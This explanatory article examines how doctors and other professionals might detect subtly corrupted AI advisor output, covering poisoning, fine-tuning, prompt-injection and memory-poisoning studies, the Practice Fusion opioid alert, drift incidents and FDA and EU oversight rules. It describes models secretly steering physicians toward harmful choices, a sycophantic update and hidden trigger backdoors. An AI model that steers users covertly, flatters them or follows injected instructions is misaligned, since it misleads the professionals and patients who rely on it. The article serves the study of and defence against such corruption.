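# How professionals relying on AI advisors could notice subtly corrupted advice

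## What is corrupted advice, and why is it hard to notice?

An AI advisor is a system built on a large language model that gives a professional a recommendation, draft or assessment, while the professional makes the decision. Doctors use such systems to check treatment plans, analysts to get through reports, and police and military officers to weigh options. This arrangement depends on the professional noticing when the system is wrong. Advice is corrupted when tampering or drift has made it systematically worse, or biased it toward someone's interest, but it still looks competent. That makes its flaws harder to notice. Most experiments on the subject use advisors that make obvious errors or promote commercial products. Only a few use an advisor that someone has altered to work against its professional users.

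In an invented example, a hospital's doctors consult an AI advisor all day and get sound answers about doses, warnings and next tests. The hospital stocks three blood thinners, A, B and C, which the guidelines treat as interchangeable for most patients. A neutral advisor would recommend each about a third of the time, but this one recommends B in 45 cases out of 100. No patient gets a drug that a competent colleague would object to, and nobody has told the doctors that the advisor favors B.

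### What the doctor sees

A large language model is a program that a developer has trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, and then trained further to answer questions usefully. The hospital's advisor consists of that model and whatever the vendor adds to it. The additions include a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator gives the model and the user normally does not see. They may also include a search tool that fetches guidelines or patient records for the model to read with the question. The model picks its words partly by chance, so it can recommend product A on Monday and product B on Tuesday in answer to the same question, even when nothing is wrong.

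The doctor sees the answer, perhaps with some references, but not the system prompt, the training data or, often, the exact version of the model. Researchers have the same trouble. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited the mental health treatments that 41 models recommend, and could pin only five to a dated, frozen version. They had to access the others through names or version labels, and developers can update the model behind some of those without notice. They also queried the models without a system prompt, and warn that answers may differ in consumer chat products, which add one along with safety layers, memory and often web search.

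### Mistake, drift or tampering?

Suppose the advisor recommends product B for a patient whose kidneys cannot clear it. That is an ordinary mistake, and a pharmacist who knows the drug can spot it by reading the recommendation. Ordinary mistakes also don't consistently favor one product, so the next one is as likely to steer a patient away from product B as toward it.

Drift is an unintended change in the quality or leaning of advice, caused by an update to the model or a change in the world it advises on. The vendor might switch to a newer model whose training text happened to mention product B more often, and B's share would climb from 33 to 45. Or the model could stay the same while a new trial shows that product C is safer for patients over eighty, making last spring's good advice out of date. In ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, Girish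 Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, argues for continuous monitoring because developers keep retraining and updating the models, so a single test can't show how they will perform later.

Tampering is a deliberate, undisclosed change to an AI advisor or its inputs that alters its advice. For example, someone at the vendor might add a line to the system prompt telling the model to recommend product B whenever the options are equivalent. An outsider might get the same result through data poisoning (planting slanted material in the training data) or prompt injection (hiding instructions in a document that the model reads and follows).

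Steering means moving a user toward an option for an undisclosed reason. An advisor that someone has tampered with can steer, and so can one that its maker designed from the start to sell a particular product, in which case there is no change to detect.

The careless update and the planted line can produce identical answers, so even thousands of answers may not reveal which one was responsible. When Flathers and colleagues asked for app recommendations, the models named the meditation apps Headspace and Calm for all 19 case descriptions, including two written so that treatment would probably be unnecessary. The audit could not determine whether this resulted from deliberate optimization or an innocent cause, such as how often the two names occur in training text.

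The cause of corrupted advice still matters to whoever has to fix it. *DeepSeek for healthcare*, a paper on models that serve a state's interests, argues that better data or algorithms can partly correct unintended bias, but that deliberate manipulation may be extremely hard to identify and resolve. That seems right, if only because someone who biases a model on purpose can keep the bias small enough to go unnoticed.

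Something close to the invented case has already happened with older software. Practice Fusion sold electronic health records that showed doctors automatic alerts while they worked. According to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the company admitted taking kickbacks from a major opioid maker to influence prescribing. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create an alert about pain, and the drug company's marketing department helped design it. The government also alleged that Practice Fusion let drug companies choose the guidelines behind alerts, set the criteria for when doctors would see them, and sometimes write the text. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote "numerous prescriptions" after alerts of this kind. The Department does not report whether any of those doctors noticed. Investigators can read the wording of fixed alerts years later,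 whereas a language model composes a new answer each time.

### Why checking each answer fails

The tilt in the invented hospital is hard to notice, first, because it affects only some topics. A cautious doctor who tests the advisor on sepsis, antibiotics and chest pain will be reassured, and rightly so for those topics, but won't have tested the ones where the advice is tilted.

Corrupted advice is also plausible. According to *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, people easily spot a language model's nonsense in a subject they know, but they can reliably avoid being misled only if they already have the correct answer. Having a correct answer would not help in the blood thinner example, because A, B and C are all correct. User satisfaction doesn't reveal the problem either. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026)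 summarizes an experiment in which 233 people took advice on everyday choices. Most of those whose advisor had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option still called it helpful.

Professionals often disagree enough that biased advice can pass as ordinary professional opinion. Flathers and colleagues designed their audit without an answer key because experts disagree about which treatments suit which patients. For the typical condition they studied, 11 different medications each appeared in at least 5% of the answers about drugs.

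In *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*, Shryock (2026) reports that researchers at Mount Sinai gave 12 models the same 33 clinical cases, with or without a real, labeled drug ad placed just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases, the models went from never choosing the drug to always choosing it. Often all the options were clinically appropriate, and the ads did not clearly push the models toward plainly inferior drugs, so a reviewer checking for bad recommendations would have found little more to object to with the ads than without them. In a subset of written-out answers, only 29.9% mentioned the ad. The first author, Mahmud Omar, said the influence "could be easy to miss in typical research evaluations". The researchers studied commercial influence on models and did not test whether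 doctors would notice it or whether prescriptions would change.

The arithmetic is similar in the invented case. Out of 100 patients who need a blood thinner, a neutral advisor would recommend product B for 33 and this one recommends it for 45, so about 12 patients get B instead of A or C. A reviewer can't tell from the charts which 12 they are and, checking each of the 100 answers individually, will correctly conclude that none is wrong.

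The tilt shows only as a consistent direction across many recommendations. A single recommendation for product B is 1.35 times as likely from the tilted advisor as from the neutral one (0.45 divided by one third), which makes it almost no evidence of a tilt. A recommendation for A or C is slight evidence against one. On these numbers, it takes about a hundred answers, on average, to raise the odds of a tilt twentyfold. A doctor who prescribes a blood thinner twice a week would need a year to collect that many answers, and would have to keep a tally.

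The doctor would also have to know that a third is the proper share, and real models rarely split their recommendations evenly. In the audit by Flathers and colleagues, the most popular medication for the typical condition appeared in 60% of the relevant answers. Sometimes such an imbalance is justified, so the doctor needs some idea of what an uncorrupted advisor would have recommended to judge whether it is suspicious.

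The same problem arises in hiring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), an article on the European Union's AI law, discusses an example from Markus Langer and colleagues in which an AI system selects three of ten female candidates and four of ten male candidates for interview. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's, which counts as evidence of unfairness by the standard in the example, though each rejection might look reasonable by itself. Selecting one more woman would close the gap. According to the article, the person overseeing the system, or a supervisor, often has to decide whether such a number reflects actual unfairness.

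Advice that is always defensible may still do harm. Product B may cost more, and drugs that are equivalent on average are not equivalent for every patient. The Mount Sinai team did not measure costs or health outcomes, so their study cannot show whether such harm occurs. There is also no reason to expect paid bias to stay within good practice. The Department of Justice said that Practice Fusion's sponsored alerts "did not always reflect accepted medical standards".

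### Noticing as signal detection

Signal detection theory is a way to measure how well people detect a faint signal in noise. Here the signal is a corrupted or wrong item, and the reviewer either questions or accepts each item.

| | Reviewer questions it | Reviewer accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| **Corrupted or wrong item** | Catch | Miss |
| **Sound item** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

The detection rate is the share of corrupted or wrong items that the reviewer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer wrongly questions. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) defines both rates the same way but calls the detection rate the "hit rate". The base rate is the share of all advice that is corrupted. When it is very low, most alarms will be false even if the reviewer is good.

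Usage of these terms varies in published work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses "hit" for accepting correct advice and "false alarm" for accepting incorrect advice, which is a miss in the table above.

Neither rate means much without the other, since a doctor who questions everything has a perfect detection rate. The theory therefore separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad items from sound ones, from the criterion, which is how much suspicion it takes before the person objects. The usual measure of sensitivity is

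d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Say one doctor questions 60% of wrong answers and 20% of sound ones, and a colleague questions 80% and 40%. Both have a d′ of about 1.1. The colleague catches more errors purely by being quicker to object, and a warning poster in the staff room might achieve as much. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) shows that the best criterion depends on the base rate and on what each kind of error costs.

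Among the 45 answers that name product B, the 12 diverted ones look exactly like the other 33. A doctor who judges them one at a time has zero sensitivity to the difference, and a more suspicious doctor would only object to more answers of both kinds. To detect the diversion, the doctor has to judge a larger unit, such as a month of answers or the advisor as a whole.

### Automation bias

Corrupted advice is also hard to notice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, and omission, where a clinician fails to act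 because the AI didn't prompt them to. A doctor would make an error of omission, for example, by not considering product C for the patient who would do best on it because the hospital's advisor never mentioned it.

The clearest estimate of automation bias in *Augmentation or erosion?* comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experimenters had planted 12 plain errors in the suggestions for the last 40 images, and no language model was involved. The review adds that fluent, confident prose might make automation bias worse, which is plausible, but none of the studies it found had tested this directly.

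Automation bias makes any corrupted advice harder to notice, but it does not explain the invented case. A doctor without that bias who gave all 45 blood thinner recommendations full attention would still approve every one.

### Three things a professional might notice

The doctor might notice that *this answer is wrong*. That takes one answer and enough knowledge to judge it.

To notice that an advisor's answers lean one way, a professional needs many answers to the same kind of question and a baseline to compare them with. The comparison would reveal the tilt toward product B, but not who caused it.

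To notice that *this advisor has changed*, a professional needs a record of how it used to answer. A change may well be an improvement, and an advisor that leaned toward product B from the day it was installed would never show a change. The version number isn't a safe guide either. Flathers and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Roy Perlis in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted silently, although its prompt and its weights (the numbers set during training) stayed the same.

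The evidence is by far the strongest on wrong answers, largely because they are easy to study. An experimenter can plant an error and count who objects. Leans and changes need longer experiments, and few people have run them on professionals. One trial suggests that professionals can notice something odd about an AI without suspecting a lean. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked through neurocritical care cases with a model that, in one condition, had secret instructions to steer them toward harmful choices. In that condition, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision. Of those 190, 49 reported something unusual about the AI. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation. The physicians were working in their own field, and the model was pushing options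 that an expert panel had agreed were harmful, so they had much more to go on than the doctors in the invented hospital.

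## How does an AI advisor become corrupted?

The physicians in the neurocritical care trial got harmful advice because researchers had given the model secret instructions. Someone can also corrupt an AI advisor by planting false text in its training data, retraining the finished model on bad examples, or slipping instructions into the material it reads. A developer can corrupt the advice by accident, through an update or a bug. Each kind of corruption leaves different traces, mostly in places where the person using the advisor never looks. The laboratory studies of such corruption tested models without having professionals read the answers.

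### Training data

Developers train language models on more text than anyone could read, much of it from the open web. In data poisoning, an attacker gets false articles into this text without needing access to the developer's computers, and the model learns the false claims along with everything else.

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated attack on The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. The researchers replaced 0.001% of the tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes) with medical misinformation, and the resulting model was more likely to repeat medical errors. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review, reports a 4.8% rise in harmful completions. The team's larger models were trained on about 105 billion tokens, so 0.001% is about a million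 tokens, or roughly 1,700 articles of the length the team used. Generating 50,000 fake articles cost less than $100, according to the study's supplement.

The team then tested the poisoned models on standard benchmarks, including MedQA, which uses questions from medical board exams, and PubMedQA, which uses questions about research abstracts. The poisoned models scored as well as the clean ones. This may be partly because the models were small, with 1.3 and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of that size probably do poorly on medical exams even when clean, so their scores have little room to drop.

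A second check did much better, catching 91.9% of the harmful passages. It uses a knowledge graph, a database that stores each medical fact as two concepts and the relation between them, such as a drug and a disease it may treat. Software breaks a passage into statements of that form and flags any it cannot match to the graph.

The check also raised many false alarms, which is not obvious from the headline figures. Of the passages it flagged, 80.3% were harmful, but that figure and the reported accuracy of 78.1% imply that about 71% of all the passages in the test were harmful and that the check flagged about 56% of the sound ones. If only one passage in a hundred were harmful, the same check would flag about 9 harmful passages and 550 sound ones in every thousand. It would also miss the tilt in the invented hospital, because product B does treat the condition.

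The poisoned models' output read like ordinary medical prose. The researchers found the harm by reading hundreds of passages on topics they knew they had poisoned. They also tried common remedies, including telling the model to follow the best evidence, giving it relevant PubMed abstracts, and training it further on about 16,000 sound questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful output. This is discouraging for a hospital that expects a vendor's search tool to correct a bad model, but the result may not apply to commercial advisors. Developers train those to follow instructions and make good use of added documents, while the team's models had only been trained to continue a given text.

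### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples to suit a particular job. A vendor may build its advisor on a model that someone else fine-tuned on bad examples.

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, tested this with 1,200 discharge notes from a Boston hospital's critical care units, using 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. The three tasks were advising on Covid-19 vaccination, prescribing drugs and recommending diagnostic tests. For each task the team trained one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on sound answers and another on harmful ones.

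The advice changed enormously. The version with clean training recommended the vaccine for 99.5% of the test patients, and the poisoned version for 20.4%. A dangerous drug combination went from 0.5% of answers to 60.2%, and MRI scans from 45.5% to 97.0%. Scores on general medical exams hardly moved, as the percentages of correct answers show:

| Task of the fine-tuned model | Training | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
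|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vaccination** | Clean | 81.9 | 73.6 | 64.3 |
| | Poisoned | 78.9 | 69.9 | 62.3 |
| **Prescribing** | Clean | 80.8 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| | Poisoned | 80.2 | 71.7 | 61.2 |
| **Diagnostic tests** | Clean | 80.2 | 72.4 | 61.6 |
| | Poisoned | 81.5 | 72.7 | 64.3 |

Yang and colleagues are a little generous in describing the clean and poisoned scores as similar. The prescribing model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA and the vaccination model lost 3.7 on MedMCQA. Each drop is more than three times its standard error, so chance is a poor explanation. But a hospital that buys a poisoned model has no clean version to compare it with. The three clean models ranged from 61.6% to 67.7% on PubMedQA, so a score of 61.2% wouldn't look unusual. The model that ordered needless scans for nearly everyone even did slightly better than its clean counterpart on all three exams.

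Each answer a doctor saw would have come with reasons. A model that advised against the vaccine might explain that the patient was too ill or had a weakened immune system, which is sometimes true. Untampered models also disagreed widely about the vaccine. GPT-4 recommended it for every test patient, while Llama-2 70B, an older open model, recommended it for 8% of them. A doctor who knew only that models differ would have had trouble identifying any particular recommendation against the vaccine as suspicious.

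A professional could catch some of the advice on sight, such as ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease or MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A doctor might also become suspicious of an advisor that recommends an MRI for almost everyone. No doctors took part in the study, so whether they would notice is unknown. The share of harmful answers rose with the share of poisoned examples, so an attacker could make the corruption less obvious by poisoning a smaller share. Earlier research also showed that a poisoned model can behave normally until a secret trigger appears in the question, in which case a doctor's spot checks would find nothing.

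When the team asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing would do far better, so the figure is presumably the share of malicious answers it caught. The poisoned models' internal weights differed from those of the clean models, but a doctor can't see the weights, and even an engineer would need a clean version for comparison.

### Documents, messages and memory

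An attacker can also corrupt an AI advisor by changing the text it processes instead of the model itself. A language model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one run of text, and it can't reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the rest. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing the attacker's instructions in that material.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports on 216 simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot, half of them with a prompt injection. The conversations covered 12 medical situations and used three cheap commercial models. Some injections used the patient's own details to justify red ginseng or an opioid. Others supplied invented studies and guidelines in favor of drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. The models gave the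 unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with an injection and in 4 of the 108 without one. Two exchanges later, after a question about safety, they maintained it in 75 of the 108 conversations with an injection.

Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku resisted the attack best, refusing all three times to recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient. In October 2025 the team tried a refined version of the attack on three leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five.

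These numbers measure what happens once an attacker has access, and they provide little evidence of how often attackers gain it. The researchers inserted the hidden text into the user's message on its way to the model, as a malicious browser extension could, so the user would have seen only their own words on the screen. The simulated users were patients, and no clinician judged the answers as a user. An obstetrician would surely reject thalidomide. Advice to take red ginseng for high blood pressure, with reasons drawn from the patient's own details, would better test whether a professional notices, and the injection worked every time in that case.

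A milder form of this is already in commercial use. Many AI assistants have a memory, which stores facts and preferences from one conversation and applies them to later ones. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes companies that try to insert themselves into this memory. They put a button offering an AI summary on a web page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled prompt that requests the summary and includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies, all real businesses, in fields that included health, finance, legal services and security.

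This is commercial tampering, and some of it concerns subjects on which professionals seek advice. A user could have noticed it by hovering over the button, which shows the full link with the request inside it, or by checking the settings page where many assistants list what they remember. When the assistant recommends a supplier a month later, nothing in its answer shows that the user once clicked the button. Only that user's account is affected, so a colleague who asks the same question may get a different answer, but neither of them has any reason to compare.

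Microsoft found the practice by looking through AI-related links in email traffic, which an individual professional can't do. The attempts are well documented, but Microsoft's researchers did not measure how much the planted memories changed later recommendations, so the extent of the harm is unclear. They report that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some earlier tricks no longer work on Microsoft's Copilot. Microsoft advises users to ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That may sometimes expose a planted preference, but the poisoned models in the study by Yang and colleagues readily produced reasons for bad advice.

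### The operator or vendor

The company that runs an advisor writes the system prompt, chooses the model and decides which sources the advisor can search. If it sells influence over the advice, the advice will be corrupt even if every security measure works.

The best real example is Practice Fusion, the records company that took money from an opioid maker for a pain alert. Its software ran on fixed rules, but the doctors were in much the same position as users of an AI advisor because they made decisions using prompts from a vendor they had no reason to suspect. Li and Zhou (2025) identify the opioid maker as Purdue Pharma, which made OxyContin, in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision* (CDS stands for clinical decision support).

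The alert went live on July 6, 2016. It first suggested that the doctor record a pain score, then led the doctor through a questionnaire about how bad the pain was and how it affected the patient's life. If the patient had reported a score of four or more twice within four months, or had a diagnosis of chronic pain, the alert showed a menu of treatments that included opioid therapy, non-opioid painkillers and other forms of pain management. Li and Zhou argue that the two steps made the suggestion look reasoned, whereas recommending opioids for everybody would have aroused suspicion.

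In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued guidelines that put non-drug and non-opioid treatments first and, when a patient needed opioids, preferred quick-acting ones to long-acting ones. Practice Fusion and the drug company circulated the guidelines internally but left them out of the alert, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020). That omission was most of what a doctor could have noticed. A doctor who knew the guidelines well might have asked why the menu offered opioids so freely, but nothing on the menu was false, and the doctor could still choose something else.

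The alert appeared about 230 million times before the company suspended it in the spring of 2019. Laine and Doctor (2020) report that the alert led to more than 700,000 pain care plans in 2016 and 2017, and that 20% to 33% of those plans involved opioids.

The scheme became public in January 2020, when federal prosecutors announced that Practice Fusion would pay $145 million. Just over $26 million of that was criminal fines and forfeiture, and the rest settled civil claims, including claims over false statements about what the software could do. The Department of Justice alleged 13 other sponsored-alert deals with drug companies, though Practice Fusion admitted only the opioid one. A lawyer at the drug company had raised concerns about the program and begun a legal review, but the arrangement continued. Jamie Weisman, a dermatologist near Atlanta who had used the software for five years,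 told the Los Angeles Times that she had learned of the deal only that week and didn't recall seeing such an alert.

To measure the alert's effect on prescribing, Li and Zhou compared the Medicare prescriptions of 5,401 doctors who had adopted Practice Fusion's software by 2015 with those of similar doctors in the same areas who used other systems. The two groups had followed the same trend before the alert. While it ran, Practice Fusion's users made 5.9% more claims for long-acting opioids than expected from the comparison group, but no more for short-acting opioids, which the alert was not designed to promote.

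For the average doctor, 5.9% is about 0.8 extra claims a year, too few for anyone to detect by looking back over their own patients. Prescriptions of these drugs were falling everywhere, so a doctor who checked would probably have seen the numbers go down and felt reassured. The excess only shows up when someone compares thousands of doctors who had the alert with thousands who didn't.

Li and Zhou conclude that experienced professionals failed to detect the manipulation. One of their arguments is that only about 0.3% of doctors changed vendor in a given year. That is weak evidence by itself, since moving a practice's records is very inconvenient and a doctor who distrusted the alert could ignore it. The prescribing figures are stronger evidence because they show that the alert worked on average, although they can't show how many doctors detected the manipulation.

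Removing the alert didn't undo the effect. From 2019 to 2021 the same doctors made 11.6% more long-acting opioid claims than the comparison predicted. Returning addicted patients don't seem to explain the excess, because it was similar among doctors who had moved to a new location or employer and so met new patients. Li and Zhou think the alert had changed the doctors' habits. The lasting effect was smaller in states where the settlement drew more public attention, which suggests that telling doctors about past corruption helps even after the software has been fixed.

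Practice Fusion and Purdue took more than two years to negotiate and build their alert. A few sentences in a language model's system prompt may be enough to corrupt its advice. When Yang and colleagues added a hidden instruction to the prompt without changing the model, the share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended the vaccine fell from 88.1% to 6.5%. The researchers advise letting users see all the prompts.

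A change to a chatbot's system prompt can quickly alter its answers. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization and bypassed its review process, and it promised to publish the prompts from then on. Users noticed the change within hours because the answers were off topic. If the new instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa, each reply would have looked like an answer to the question, and users would have had to know the subject to object. The change was political and reached the general public, so the incident is weak evidence about professionals.

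### Drift

Advice can also become corrupted without anyone intending it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Users complained and mocked it online, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to the company, one cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had released the update after it did well in the usual tests and people in a small trial liked it, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

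Again the general public noticed, and the fault was obvious. A milder version could do more damage in a clinic or an intelligence office. A doctor who suggests a diagnosis and is told it is a good one may mistake this for an independent opinion. Few people question agreement because it is pleasant, and the users in OpenAI's trial evidently preferred the worse advisor.

In August and early September 2025, three bugs in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models made some answers worse. One sent requests to servers set up for a different kind of job, affecting fewer than 1% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, which anyone could see, but most of the damage was less obvious. Anthropic's own tests had not detected the problem. Users complained, but Anthropic wrote afterwards that it had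 trouble telling the first complaints from the usual ones about normal variation in answers. The model's name stayed the same throughout, and a user who got a poor answer in August might have got a good one by asking again.

These episodes lasted only days or weeks because many people used the same model and complained in public. Far fewer people see a shift in one kind of specialist advice. The silent change in depression advice that Roy Perlis reported was discovered because a researcher was measuring it.

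An advisor can also go out of date without changing, when the cases it meets no longer match the data it was built on. This mismatch is called dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) discusses systems that predict a patient's risk, and was written before doctors had chatbots. Its main example is an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020, after Covid-19 had filled wards with patients whose fevers had a different cause.

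Nurses reported too many alerts, and the hospital paused its sepsis alert system between three and four weeks after its first Covid-19 admission. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later confirmed the nurses' concern in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. Across four hospital systems, the number of patients was 35% lower in the three weeks after the first Covid-19 case than in the three weeks before, yet daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

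That was a success for frontline staff, but they may not have detected an error. Finlayson and colleagues call the alerts spurious. Wong and colleagues did not check the model's accuracy, and point out that the patients left in the hospitals were sicker on average, so more alerts might have been justified. The nurses noticed the volume of alerts because of the interruptions. If the model had drifted the other way and stopped sending alerts, there would have been no interruptions to notice.

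Finlayson and colleagues list signs that clinicians can watch for, and several carry over to AI advisors:

- The hospital has changed its equipment, record software or coding rules, and the system's output looks different afterwards.
- The system is now advising on a group of patients it rarely met before, or in a new setting such as an outpatient clinic.
- A new treatment or disease has arrived, and the system keeps putting the risk too high or too low.

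Most of these are changes in the hospital or in medicine at large, so a doctor can act on them without having spotted a bad answer. For example, a doctor who reads that a trial has overturned last year's guideline has a reason to check what the advisor recommends now. The list is much less useful against tampering, because a vendor can take money to promote a drug without any such change occurring.

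The letter also calls for clinicians to note when a system's output differs from their own judgment. This works for a sudden change, like the one in Michigan, but is less reliable when the advice changes gradually, because the clinician's judgment may change with it. Practice Fusion's users were still prescribing more long-acting opioids than expected in the years after the alert ended, when they no longer had its advice to compare with their own judgment.

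## Who is expected to notice, and how much checking would it take?

Finlayson and colleagues only advised clinicians to compare a system's output with their own judgment, but lawmakers have gone further. American law exempts some medical software from device regulation because a clinician can review its recommendations, and the European Union will require organizations to assign people to oversee high-risk AI systems. These rules suit plain errors much better than corrupted advice, which a professional may be unable to catch even with unlimited time.

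### The American test

In the United States, software that helps to diagnose or treat a disease is normally a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support software that meets four criteria:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
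- It supports a health professional's decisions or gives the professional recommendations.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion leaves the checking to the clinician. The software must be intended to make review possible, but the vendor doesn't have to show that clinicians actually review anything. The FDA does note that some developers may need to run usability tests.

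The FDA's current, non-binding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that vendors tell clinicians, among other things, the software's purpose, the patient data it needs, how the developer built and tested it, and whether anything in this patient's data is missing or unexpected. A doctor with this information could catch many plain errors, such as a recommendation based on last year's kidney test, but would not learn that the system prompt favors product B.

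The FDA also wants the clinician to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching the patient's record to a guideline. That is feasible for software with fixed rules. A language model can also write out a rationale, but the rationale may omit what influenced the recommendation, just as most of the written-out answers in the Mount Sinai study did not mention the drug ad.

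The advisor in the invented hospital could probably pass the FDA's test. The FDA accepts a prioritized list of treatments as a recommendation, so the vendor could have the advisor list all three blood thinners and put product B first more often than it should. A doctor who reviewed the basis for the recommendation would correctly find that product B suits the patient.

Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA also says that urgency increases automation bias. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* notes that in 2026 the agency dropped urgency and automation bias from its discussion of the third criterion, which leaves more software unregulated. The guidance still applies both to the fourth. Too many routine recommendations can also leave a clinician without time for a review.

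### The European duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The main duties concern high-risk systems, which, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, include systems that assess whether someone can get a job or a loan, and some that police use to assess a person's risk of committing a crime. Most clinical decision support software also qualifies because medical device law already requires an outside body to assess it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

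*Article 14*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to detect "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance", remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override or stop the system. *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, support them, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months.

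"Unexpected performance" is broad enough to include corrupted advice, but overseers have to know what to expect. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, which helps them notice plain errors but not an advisor that swaps one suitable blood thinner for another, because the swap doesn't lower its accuracy.

*Article 15* of the Act, also in the Commission's edition, deals with tampering more directly by requiring the system itself to resist attack. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent and detect data poisoning. It makes sense to give the provider this duty, since the poisoned models in the studies by Alber, Yang and their colleagues did about as well on exams as clean ones. But the article refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a provider that sells influence over its own advice, as Practice Fusion did, is not one. The Act's separate ban on some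 kinds of manipulation might cover an extreme case.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that the Act makes only the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, although the bias arises at the deployer's workplace, where workload and training affect it. A provider might think a warning in the manual fulfils this duty. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because one bad decision rarely proves automation bias and nobody may know what the right decision was. The article suggests that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. This might expose an overseer who approved everything in two seconds, but it would not expose one who considered the advice carefully and still approved product B.

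*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses ways to test oversight, from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that a hospital has appointed and trained an overseer. To find out whether the overseer notices bad advice, someone has to put known faults into the advice and count how many the overseer catches.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and policing, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. A type of system lawfully on the market before the relevant date gets a grace period for as long as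 its design stays the same. The Commission may limit the oversight requirements for products covered by sector laws that protect people equally well.

The Omnibus also softened a duty that already applies. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to help staff develop that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

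### Malpractice

An American malpractice court generally asks whether the doctor gave the care that a reasonably competent doctor would have given. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applies this test to AI advice. A doctor who follows an AI's recommendation is usually not liable for harm to the patient if the recommended care was standard, but may be if it was unusual. The law therefore gives doctors a reason to question advice that departs from normal practice, but almost none to question advice within it. The invented hospital's doctors could prescribe product B for years with little risk of losing a lawsuit over the tilt.

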